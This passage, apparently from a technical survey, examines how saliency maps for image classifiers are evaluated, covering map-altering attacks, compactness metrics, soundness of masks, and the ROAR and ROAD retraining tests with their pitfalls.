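times the average infidelity of the original map over the neighbouring images. $C_1$ is small if the score responds to the perturbation in nearly the same way at neighbouring images, compared with the errors of their maps. $C_2$ is small if those errors have different signs and cancel in the average. With $C_1$ = 0.01 and $C_2$ = 0.5, for example, smoothing cuts infidelity to at most 62.5% of that average. The theorem's stated condition, $C_1$ ≤ 1/√2, is too loose, because the factor is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. If the maps' errors all point in the same direction, averaging cannot remove them, and the bound promises no improvement.

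### Attacks that change the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that an attacker can alter an image imperceptibly and change its saliency map significantly. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated maps with nearly imperceptible changes that year. According to Sarpong and Commey, such attacks can produce arbitrary maps while hardly affecting the prediction. An attacker can search for an image y close to x that minimises

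$$\lVert\varphi(y)-\text{target map}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\big(f(y)-f(x)\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the attacker's target, and the second, with weight γ, holds the score in place.

A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the map is unfaithful, because two images can have the same score and different gradients. Suppose a four-tile image shows tile a fully and tile b at 66%, with c and d hidden. The sum is 0.996, and the gradient is 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Raising b to 68% takes the sum to 1.008, just over the cap of 1, so the gradient map goes blank although the score rises by only 0.004. Both gradient maps are correct, and they differ because the model's gradient changes abruptly at the cap. The Integrated Gradients map hardly changes, with tile a's value going from 0.600 to 0.595.

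Instability counts against a map when its predictions change more than the model's behaviour does. Suppose a map predicts that hiding a region will lower the score by 0.8, and after an attack it predicts 0.1. If the attack changed the score by at most 0.05, both for the full image and with the region hidden, then the actual drop changed by at most 0.1. The prediction changed by 0.7, at least 0.6 more than the actual drop, so it must be wrong by at least 0.3 for one of the two images. Yeh and colleagues prove the general result that if a map changes much more than the score, it must have high infidelity somewhere nearby.

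One practical check for an attacked image is therefore to hide the same regions in the original and altered versions and compare the drops in score. If the drops match but the maps disagree about those regions, at least one map is wrong. If the drops differ too, the attack has changed what the model relies on, and a faithful map should show it. A mismatch is weak evidence against a gradient map used only to predict the effects of tiny changes, because the effects it predicts are tiny for both images. But people usually use a heatmap to judge whole regions, and a map that an attacker can redraw is poor evidence for that, even if every derivative in it is correct.

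Smoother networks are harder to attack in this way. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with Softplus, which rounds off the corner at zero, infidelity also fell significantly. But the new maps explain the smoothed network, not the original one.

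## Compactness tests: how small a region is enough

If a map highlights what the classifier relies on, the classifier should recognise the object from a small highlighted region alone and fail to recognise it when a small region is removed. Compactness tests measure how small these regions can be.

### Keeping or destroying a decision

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents it. In their photograph of seals, part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident in "seal". The destroying region was much larger and covered the evidence for all the seals.

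Both definitions need a threshold for what counts as confident, and the four-tile model shows how much depends on it:

| Threshold | Fewest tiles that keep the score at or above it | Fewest tiles whose removal takes the score below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | a, b or c | a, b and c |
| 0.5 | a or b | a and b |
| 0.65 | any two of a, b and c | any two of a, b and c |
| 1 | a and b | a or b |

At a threshold of 0.5, one tile is enough to preserve the decision and two must be removed to destroy it, whereas at a threshold of 1, preserving it takes two tiles and removing one destroys it. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the regions as the smallest ones that preserve or change the original output, which here means a threshold of 1. Its definition would therefore select different tiles than a threshold of 0.5 would.

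If showing more of the image never lowers the score, any sufficient region left intact will keep the score high. A destroying region must therefore overlap every sufficient region, so redundant evidence makes it larger.

### Minimal deletion sets

Fong and Vedaldi thresholded each saliency map at several brightness levels, drew the tightest box around what remained and blurred the image inside it. They recorded the smallest box that suppressed the class probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. Their own optimised masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. But they had optimised those masks to suppress the score with little blurring, so this result mostly confirms that the optimisation worked.

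The minimal deletion set is a related measure that uses a change in the predicted class as its threshold. Møller and colleagues set pixels to zero in the order given by each map and recorded the share removed before the prediction changed:

| Map | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained map | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| RISE | 24.2% | 43.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.3% | 53.2% |

The comparison doesn't include removal in random order, so it doesn't show how much of the image one could remove at random before the prediction changed. The threshold also varies from image to image. If the classifier scores "desk" only slightly above "table", minor damage almost anywhere can change the predicted class.

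Despite its name, the measure may not find the smallest set, because it only tries sets made of the top tiles in one ranking. Suppose the score is the larger of 0.6a and b × c. The best single tile to show is a, but the best pair is b and c, and no ranking can have a first and also have b and c as its top two. Møller and colleagues point out that using any single map means assuming that the best sets are nested, which they consider unrealistic for many real models.

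### The saliency metric

Dabkowski and Gal turned the smallest sufficient region into a score. They keep the part of the map above a cutoff, crop the image to the tightest rectangle that contains it, enlarge the crop to the classifier's input size and run the classifier. If the crop covers a share a of the image and the class gets probability p, the saliency metric is

$$s(a,p)=\log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big)-\log p$$

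Lower scores are better. A crop of 10% of the image with a probability of 0.9 scores log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, while a crop of 50% with a probability of 0.95 scores −0.64. The floor of 0.05 stops tiny crops from dominating the results.

Halving the area improves the score as much as doubling the probability, which has odd consequences. A crop covering 5% of the image with a probability of only 0.1 scores −0.69, slightly better than the half-image crop that the classifier recognises almost perfectly.

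Unlike a mask, a crop needs no replacement value for the removed pixels, and a plain rectangle can't carry a hidden pattern. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask whose changes to the image are almost invisible but which made a classifier miss a tabby cat it had recognised with high confidence.

But cropping also changes the image. A square crop covering 10% of the image's area becomes about 3.2 times as wide and as tall when enlarged, and the resizing ignores proportions, so a strip five times as long as it is wide becomes a square. Enlarging an object may make it easier for the classifier to recognise, while stretching it may make it harder. The rectangle also includes pixels that the map did not highlight. If a map correctly highlights two objects in opposite corners, the crop is nearly the whole image, and one stray bright pixel can have the same effect.

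Dabkowski and Gal reported these averages for the classifier GoogLeNet on ImageNet:

| Crop | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Box drawn by people around the object | 0.284 |
| Masks from a network trained to find small sufficient regions | 0.318 |
| Gradient map | 0.451 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

The central box uses no map but improves on the whole image by 0.721. Halving the area accounts for 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) of this improvement. ImageNet photographs often have a large object in the middle, so a map can do well on this test by highlighting the centre.

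Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, confirmed this on Imagenette with a ResNet-50. A soft blob in the centre, identical for every image, scored −0.97, better than all five earlier saliency methods they tested, the best of which scored −0.85. Gradient times input scored −0.35, the same as a random map.

Researchers still use the metric. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used it to compare ordinary LIME with a version that fills hidden segments with generated content. The average score over 100 images was −1.63 for ordinary LIME and −1.82 for the best of their four versions, so the ratio of area to probability was typically about 17% lower. They tried 20 cutoffs per image and kept the best score, so these scores can't be compared with scores from a single cutoff. They did not report scores for a random map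 or a central box.

### Measuring information instead of area

The smallest region sufficient for a classification can leave out important evidence. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, give the example of a husky in front of snow. The husky may be enough for the correct label, but a user would also want to know that the snow is important. They therefore measure performance as they bring more of the image back into focus.

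One compactness test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, as in an additive test, but plots the result against the amount of information in the image instead of the number of restored pixels. It estimates information by dividing the image's compressed file size by that of the original. One curve shows accuracy across the dataset, and the other shows the class probability as a share of its value for the original image.

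One objection to counting pixels is that a few pixels along edges can convey more than the same number in a smooth area. For example, a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur. Counting pixels also puts maps with connected regions at a disadvantage, because scattered pixels can span much of the image.

| Method, ResNet-50 | Area under the probability curve | Area under the accuracy curve |
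|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 |
| Random map | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 |

XRAI, the researchers' own method, sums Integrated Gradients over each image segment and ranks the segments by attribution per unit area. XRAI and Grad-CAM, which both highlight connected regions, scored well above the other methods. On the accuracy curve, the edge detector scored higher than both the gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

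File size is a biased measure too. Isolated sharp dots on a blurred background compress badly, so a grainy map reaches the size limit quickly, which probably explains some of the region-based methods' lead. File size also reflects how hard an image is to compress, not how useful it is to the classifier. Sharp grass behind a dog takes up many bytes even if the classifier ignores it.

### Measures that never consult the model

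Some measures of compactness look only at the map. The Gini index, which *Smaller is Better* (2025) uses to measure sparsity, sorts a map's d non-negative values from smallest to largest and computes

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\varphi_{(k)}}{\sum_i\varphi_i}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The Gini index is 0 if all values are equal. If only one of the d values is non-zero, the index is 1 − 1/d, which is practically 1 for a photograph. Entropy, another measure of compactness, treats each pixel's share of the total as a probability p and sums −p log p over all pixels. It is lowest when only one pixel is non-zero.

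The Gini index and entropy can show that a map is simple to read, but not that it is right. For the full four-tile image, the Integrated Gradients map has a Gini index of 0.44 and an entropy of 0.91. A map that puts all the credit on tile d, which the model ignores, has the best possible values for four tiles, a Gini index of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.

A good map can score low on sparsity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a satellite image labelled "forest", in which trees cover almost the whole picture. The occlusion map highlighted most of the image and was easy to interpret, but its sparsity was only 0.08, while a map from layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.47.

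*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) introduces the Compact Activation Score, which multiplies the relative strength of a local map by the total number of positions divided by the number it highlights. If two maps have equal strength, one that highlights half as many positions scores twice as high. On bird photographs with a ResNet-50, the paper's own method scored 9.53, Guided Backpropagation 5.76 and Integrated Gradients 4.21. But a high score doesn't show that the highlighted region is sufficient, because the strength comes from the attributions themselves and the formula doesn't include running the classifier on that region alone.

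### Is a smaller map better?

A test of saliency maps has to account for the size of the highlighted region. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues built a fake method that highlights every pixel except the one in the top left corner. Multiplying the image by this map leaves the image almost unchanged, so the classifier loses almost no confidence. To penalise such maps, they combined three measures into one score: the loss of confidence, the average brightness of the map, and how much the map changes when recomputed on the masked image.

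| Method, VGG-16 | Size of the map | Loss of confidence | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 13.7% | 73.8% | 46.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.7% | 66.4% | 53.5 |
| Score-CAM | 20.3% | 26.1% | 81.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 26.3% | 32.9% | 75.7 |
| Fake map | 100% | 0.15% | 0.01 |

The classifier lost about two thirds or more of its confidence with the two smallest maps. It lost much less with Score-CAM's maps, which were slightly larger, so choosing the smallest map would have been a mistake here.

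The smallest sufficient region can still mislead. As with the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, a minimal map of the four-tile image at a threshold of 0.5 shows either a or b, without showing that the other would work just as well. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) makes a similar objection to the saliency metric, which scores a map of a dog's face better than a map of the whole dog because the face is enough for the label. That ranking is reasonable for judging what suffices, but the classifier may also have used the body.

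A mask can also produce a confident prediction through its own shape. Gupta and colleagues searched for masks that supported wrong labels on CIFAR-10. The classifier gave probabilities of at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the full photograph of a ship and to "frog" for that of a bird. With masks applied to the same photographs, the additive area reached 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog", even though the search penalised rough masks. If a mask can raise the score for "frog" using pixels from a bird, a high score for "bird" from a similar mask is weak evidence about why the classifier chose "bird".

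### Completeness and soundness of masks

Gupta and colleagues respond by treating a mask as a proof that the model assigns a label. A good proof system can prove true statements (completeness) and cannot prove false ones (soundness). This completeness is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The method has to produce a map for every label. Let f be the label's probability on the full image and g the additive area for that label's map, with grey in place of hidden pixels. Leaving out two small constants, which help the scores ignore very small probabilities, the formulas are

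$$\text{completeness}=\min\left(\frac{g}{f},\,1\right),\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\left(\frac{f}{g},\,1\right)$$

Each score is the worst value over all labels for an image, averaged over images. Both scores are high only if g is close to f, so a label to which the model gives a low probability must keep a low probability when the mask shows the supposed evidence for it.

In one photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Masks with a weak smoothness penalty reached areas of 0.70 for "desk" and 0.29 for "desktop computer". They were fully complete, but their soundness was only 0.44 because they more than doubled the support for "desktop computer". A stronger penalty reduced the areas to 0.65 and 0.15, which lowered completeness to 0.97 and raised soundness to 0.89.

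A linear model shows why smoothness helps. Suppose four inputs contribute +0.5, −0.3, +0.5 and −0.3, so the total is positive. A mask that can pick any inputs could keep only the two negative ones and support the wrong label, but any two neighbours sum to +0.2, so a mask that must keep two neighbours supports the right one. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for inputs in random order, masks made of long enough runs of neighbours support the right label with high probability. Pixels are not in random order, so the case for smoothness in photographs depends on experiments.

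They tested 1,000 Imagenette images. When searching for their own masks, they fill the hidden area with pixels from a random training image. By default, they learn a coarse mask, enlarge it and use the stronger smoothness penalty.

| Map | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their mask, default settings | −0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weaker smoothness penalty | −1.01 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
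| Mask learned at full resolution | −1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | −0.85 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | −0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | −0.35 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Central blob | −0.97 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | −0.35 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The full-resolution masks scored best in the table on the saliency metric, which measures compactness, but their soundness was the worst, lower even than the random map's. Enlarging a coarse mask lowered completeness by 0.02 and raised soundness by 0.26. These results are good evidence that compactness tests need to be paired with a check against wrong labels.

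The soundness score has its own flaw, because it can penalise a correct map. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and the classifier gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. A faithful map for "cat" restores the cat first. While the dog is still hidden, the probability of "cat" may rise well above 0.1, since "dog" no longer competes with it. If the area is 0.5, soundness is only 0.2. Some of the extra support for "desktop computer" could have arisen this way, but the support for the frog could not, because the photograph of the bird contained no frog.

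A method can also get a good soundness score by computing a mask for the top label and reusing it for every other label. One earlier method in the comparison scored 0.84 this way. When Gupta and colleagues reused their own masks, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. Guided Backpropagation could benefit in the same way, because its maps hardly change with the class. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured completeness on wrong labels that the model considered at least 1% likely, and the reused masks scored badly on this test.

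## Retraining the model without the highlighted pixels

In a subtractive test, the score may fall only because the altered image is out-of-distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to rule this out with a test called ROAR, introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018, final version 2019), which trains a new network on images with the highlighted pixels removed. If those pixels held the evidence for the class, the new network should classify poorly, however well it has adapted to the gaps. Nielsen and colleagues later used the name ROAR for their altered version of the test.

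### The protocol

The researchers train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets. In each image they replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour of the dataset. They then train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced. A better map should lead to lower accuracy.

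Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 and three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They counted 18 ways of ranking pixels, built around the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel edge filter, did not depend on the model. The researchers tested five levels of removal and ran a second version of the test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, which required 540 altered datasets. Training five networks on each takes 2,700 runs, which is the main practical objection to the method.

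### A test with sixteen features

Before using photographs, Hooker and colleagues tried the protocol on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number z is positive:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

Here **a** and **d** are fixed lists of 16 numbers, and η and **ε** are random noise. Only the first four entries of **a** are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. All 16 features share the noise η.

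The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the features in what they considered the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would have with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones. They concluded that only the retraining test had shown the ranking to be bad.

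The algebra supports a different reading. The shared noise η is much stronger than the signal, and the 12 uninformative features are useful for estimating it and subtracting it. In the least-squares model, the weight of an uninformative feature i is proportional to

$$-\,d_i\,\frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2+0.01}$$

which is zero only by coincidence. The original model therefore did depend on those features, and its accuracy fell because it could no longer cancel the noise. A retrained model can cancel it by comparing the four informative features with each other. So the test without retraining was right about the original model, and the test with retraining was right about the data.

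### What happened on photographs

Networks retrained on ImageNet after a random 90% of the pixels in each image had been replaced reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on clean images. The original network, without retraining, reached 0.5% on the altered images. Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost, so that part of the loss can be attributed to the original network's unfamiliarity with the replaced pixels.

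The next table gives the accuracy of retrained networks with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower is better.

| Dataset and base map | Alone | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap, gradient | 56.1 | 65.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Birdsnap, Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 64.5 | 14.9 | 16.4 |
| Birdsnap, Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Food 101, gradient | 78.4 | 83.1 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
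| Food 101, Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 82.9 | 27.8 | 25.2 |
| Food 101, Guided Backpropagation | 75.7 | 69.2 | 25.0 | 23.9 |

A random ranking scored 38.1 on Birdsnap and 68.4 on Food 101, and the edge filter scored 44.3 and 69.6. All three base methods did worse than both controls. The same happened on ImageNet, where the gradient scored 66.8, Integrated Gradients 68.2 and Guided Backpropagation 70.4. However, with only 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets, for example 58.5 against 60.1 on Birdsnap.

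Ordinary SmoothGrad made the gradient and Integrated Gradients even worse on these two datasets. It improved Guided Backpropagation, but not enough to beat a random choice of pixels when 90% were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, lowered accuracy sharply with every base map. On ImageNet, applying them to the gradient reduced accuracy to 11.1% and 10.4% respectively.

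Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on Birdsnap and CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation again did poorly. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, smooth maps, did much better.

Another version of the test, keep-and-retrain, keeps the top-ranked pixels, so a good map should leave accuracy high. Hooker and colleagues found that the methods scored within a narrow range and called the test a poor discriminator, but their Birdsnap results separate the methods better than that suggests. With 10% of the pixels kept, accuracy was 37.2% for a random ranking, 47.8% for VarGrad with Guided Backpropagation, 57.5% for the gradient, 62.6% for Integrated Gradients and 65.4% for smoothed Integrated Gradients, about a point below the 66.7% for clean images. The base methods easily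 beat random on this test, and the squared versions mostly did worse than the plain ones. Keep-and-retrain alone would therefore have favored ordinary SmoothGrad.

### The information left for a new model

Nielsen and colleagues objected that retraining tests a map on a different model from the one it should explain. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* makes the same point, and *GANMEX* (2020) treats the result as a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Using the test as evidence about the original model requires assuming that the two networks learn the same features, an assumption that *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) lists as the test's major limitation. That paper defends the assumption by citing evidence that networks of the same design learn similar features on different training runs. But those runs used the same data, whereas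 here the new network trains on images without the highlighted pixels.

Redundant evidence is where this matters most. Suppose a dataset of four-tile images has two classes. Tiles a, b and d are all shown in one class and all hidden in the other, while c is shown half the time in both. The four-tile model separates the classes perfectly using a and b, and it ignores d. Now hide tiles in the same order in every image and train a new model each time:

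| Tiles removed | Order a, b, c, d | Order d, a, b, c | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The faithful order, a, b, c, d, gets the worst result because the new model switches to tile d. The order that starts with the irrelevant tile gets the best result. A map that describes its model correctly can therefore score below random.

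Hooker and colleagues warn of this problem for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as decision stumps. For these models, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one, and they recommend recomputing the maps after each retraining. They consider deep networks exempt because every input can contribute to the prediction. But that guarantees little, since training doesn't force a network to use each piece of evidence in proportion to its value. Hooker and colleagues also expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop when the last copy of the evidence is removed. The table above shows such a drop for both orders, so the drop doesn't reveal which order was faithful.

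Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, point out that redundancy can also hide differences between maps. For example, two images from different classes might differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another and hardly at all in a third. Either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only when both are removed. Two maps that rank these two pixels in opposite orders therefore get the same result. Park and colleagues propose gradually subtracting the map from the image and using a diffusion model to make the result look natural again. However, the diffusion model may restore or invent evidence.

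### Pixels that count against the class

A signed map ranks strongly negative pixels last, so the test removes them last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that these pixels reveal the class. In one of their digit examples, the negative pixels of a 7 form a 1. This shape remains after the removal, and the retrained network can learn to associate it with the class 7.

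A pixel can even get a negative score for a class whose logit it raises. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" have equal logits, and a patch of fur raises the "dog" logit by 1 and the "wolf" logit by 2. The fur is evidence for "dog", but it lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.27. A saliency map computed from the probability therefore gives the fur a negative score, and the test does not remove it.

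The figures of Hooker and colleagues fit this explanation well. With the smoothed gradient on Food 101, a network trained on the top 10% of pixels reached 83.3%, and one trained on the bottom 10% reached 83.1%. Clean images gave 84.5%. The two ends of the ranking were equally useful, as one would expect if large positive and large negative values both lie on the food. Cai and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10:

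| Accuracy after retraining | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% left | 78.6 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Gradient, bottom 10% left | 88.9 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| Gradient, top 10% left | 94.4 | 72.6 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad, bottom 10% left | 89.3 | 84.2 | 65.9 |
| SmoothGrad, top 10% left | 97.3 | 83.5 | 62.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, bottom 10% left | 97.0 | 79.5 | 60.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, top 10% left | 99.0 | 83.9 | 72.0 |

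Squared maps have no negative values, so Hooker and colleagues were comparing rankings by size with rankings by signed value. They found that squaring without averaging improved all three base methods and made them slightly better than random. Ranking by signed value can therefore explain why the base methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better than random.

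Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top pixels. To save computation, they fine-tune the original network on the altered images instead of training a new one, and in the fastest version they adjust only its last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the original model, because the layers that detect features don't change.

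The paper's case for the new test is partly circular. It counts Integrated Gradients' first place as a success because the method's theory predicts it, but a test that can only confirm the theory can't be used to check it. The test also replaces removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours that method. The test did produce a surprising result on ImageNet, where Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking for the transformer Swin-T. The best method was a version that adds fresh noise at each point on the path, which estimates Integrated SmoothGrad with less computation.

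### When the hole gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a retrained network can also use the position of the removed pixels to classify an image. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and the test cuts it out. The retrained network can still classify every picture correctly from the side the hole is on, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

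To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, black-and-white images that record which pixels a map would remove. With masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for complete photographs. In the ordinary retraining test with the same method, accuracy was 74.9% with 10% of the pixels removed and 75.0% with 50% removed. The lack of any drop suggests that the network was using the pattern of removed pixels to classify the images, rather than depending on the pixels that remained.

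This complicates the argument about negative pixels, because the high accuracy that remains after removal with a smoothed map could come from those pixels, from the outline of the hole, or from both. Accuracy alone can't separate them. Keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them doesn't solve the problem either, since a map that kept the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for the other would get a perfect score without showing anything about the model.

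Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the class information in the image for someone who already knows the mask. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. If the removed pixels all have one recognisable colour, the altered image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the class information leaked by the mask.

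A map computed for the true class leaks in a similar way, because the pixels it selects depend on that class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives an example from medical text, in which a discharge note says that a patient "denies chest pain" and the full note implies a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. The paper proves that features selected with knowledge of the true label can predict the label better than all the features together.

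*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a remedy called EVAL-X, which trains one network on images with random parts missing and uses it to score every map. Because the shapes of the missing parts are unrelated to the class, the network cannot learn to infer the class from them. Nielsen and colleagues similarly retrained on images with random gaps. Training one network also takes far less computation than training one per map.

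### Filling the holes instead of retraining

To make removed pixels hard to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the unknown values depend on each other, so the method solves for all of them at once. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages by their smoothness. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no errors when they had a fixed colour, but many more when they were infilled this way.

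Infilled images are also more like the original classifier's training images, which makes retraining less necessary. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining. When they removed the most salient pixels first, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 if they replaced the pixels with a fixed colour and 0.84 if they infilled them. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

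Infilling changed the ranking of the methods. With a fixed colour and retraining, smoothed Integrated Gradients was the worst of four versions of Integrated Gradients when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, and the best when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. With infilling, it was the best in both cases, followed by the plain version, the squared version and VarGrad. This order is nearly the opposite of what Hooker and colleagues found on larger photographs, although the squared version of Guided Backpropagation remained among the best methods.

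The gain in consistency only partly carried over to Food 101. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed well (correlation 0.81). But without retraining, the rankings from removing the top pixels first and the bottom pixels first had a correlation of −0.03 with infilling, compared with 0.32 with a fixed colour. On CIFAR-10, infilling had raised this correlation from 0.01 to 0.58. The scores on Food 101 were often close together, so small differences could reorder the methods. ROAD is a reasonable replacement for retraining, but the evidence that it gives one stable ranking comes from very small images.

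### The advantage of blurry maps

Khakzar and colleagues suspected that graininess was part of the problem. A grainy map removes scattered pixels, so a new network can still see bits of every feature between them, while a smooth map covers the feature completely. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper revised in 2026, tested the idea with two rankings that contain no information about any model. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

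| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When 90% of the pixels are removed, the shape of the removed area alone changes accuracy by almost 57 points. Removing scattered random pixels is therefore far too weak a control for a map that highlights connected regions.

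Song and colleagues also prove that a map can do better in the test after losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is the value of the left pixel. A map gives one pixel the value 2 and the other 1, and which pixel gets the 2 depends on the model. Removing the top-ranked pixel leaves the left one in place half the time, so a new classifier can be right 75% of the time. Song and colleagues then replace the map's two values with their sum, 3, for the left pixel and slightly less than 3 for the right. The new map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. It always removes the left pixel, and accuracy falls to 50%, which the test counts as a better result.

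The proof shows only that this can happen. The altered map does well because it happens to put the informative pixel first, and the opposite choice would have made the result worse. To see whether something similar happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred maps slightly before running the tests. They used three datasets (CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers), nine kinds of map including controls, and removal of 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons for each test. Blurring improved the mean result in 76 comparisons with ROAR and 78 with ROAD. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74 with ROAR and 76 with ROAD. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already so coarse that blurring hardly changes them.

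These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, and some of the differences were small. Part of the effect also has an innocent explanation. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but if a map is noisy and neighbouring pixels have similar importance, averaging them produces a better ranking. The experiment with random rectangles doesn't have this ambiguity, because a random map contains no information about the model to recover.

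Song and colleagues also measured how much each mask varies from pixel to pixel. Across methods, a linear fit on this variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. But a faithful map of a bird would also form a connected region, so even this strong association doesn't show how much of a method's success comes from its smoothness.

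### How much of the squared maps' success is blur?

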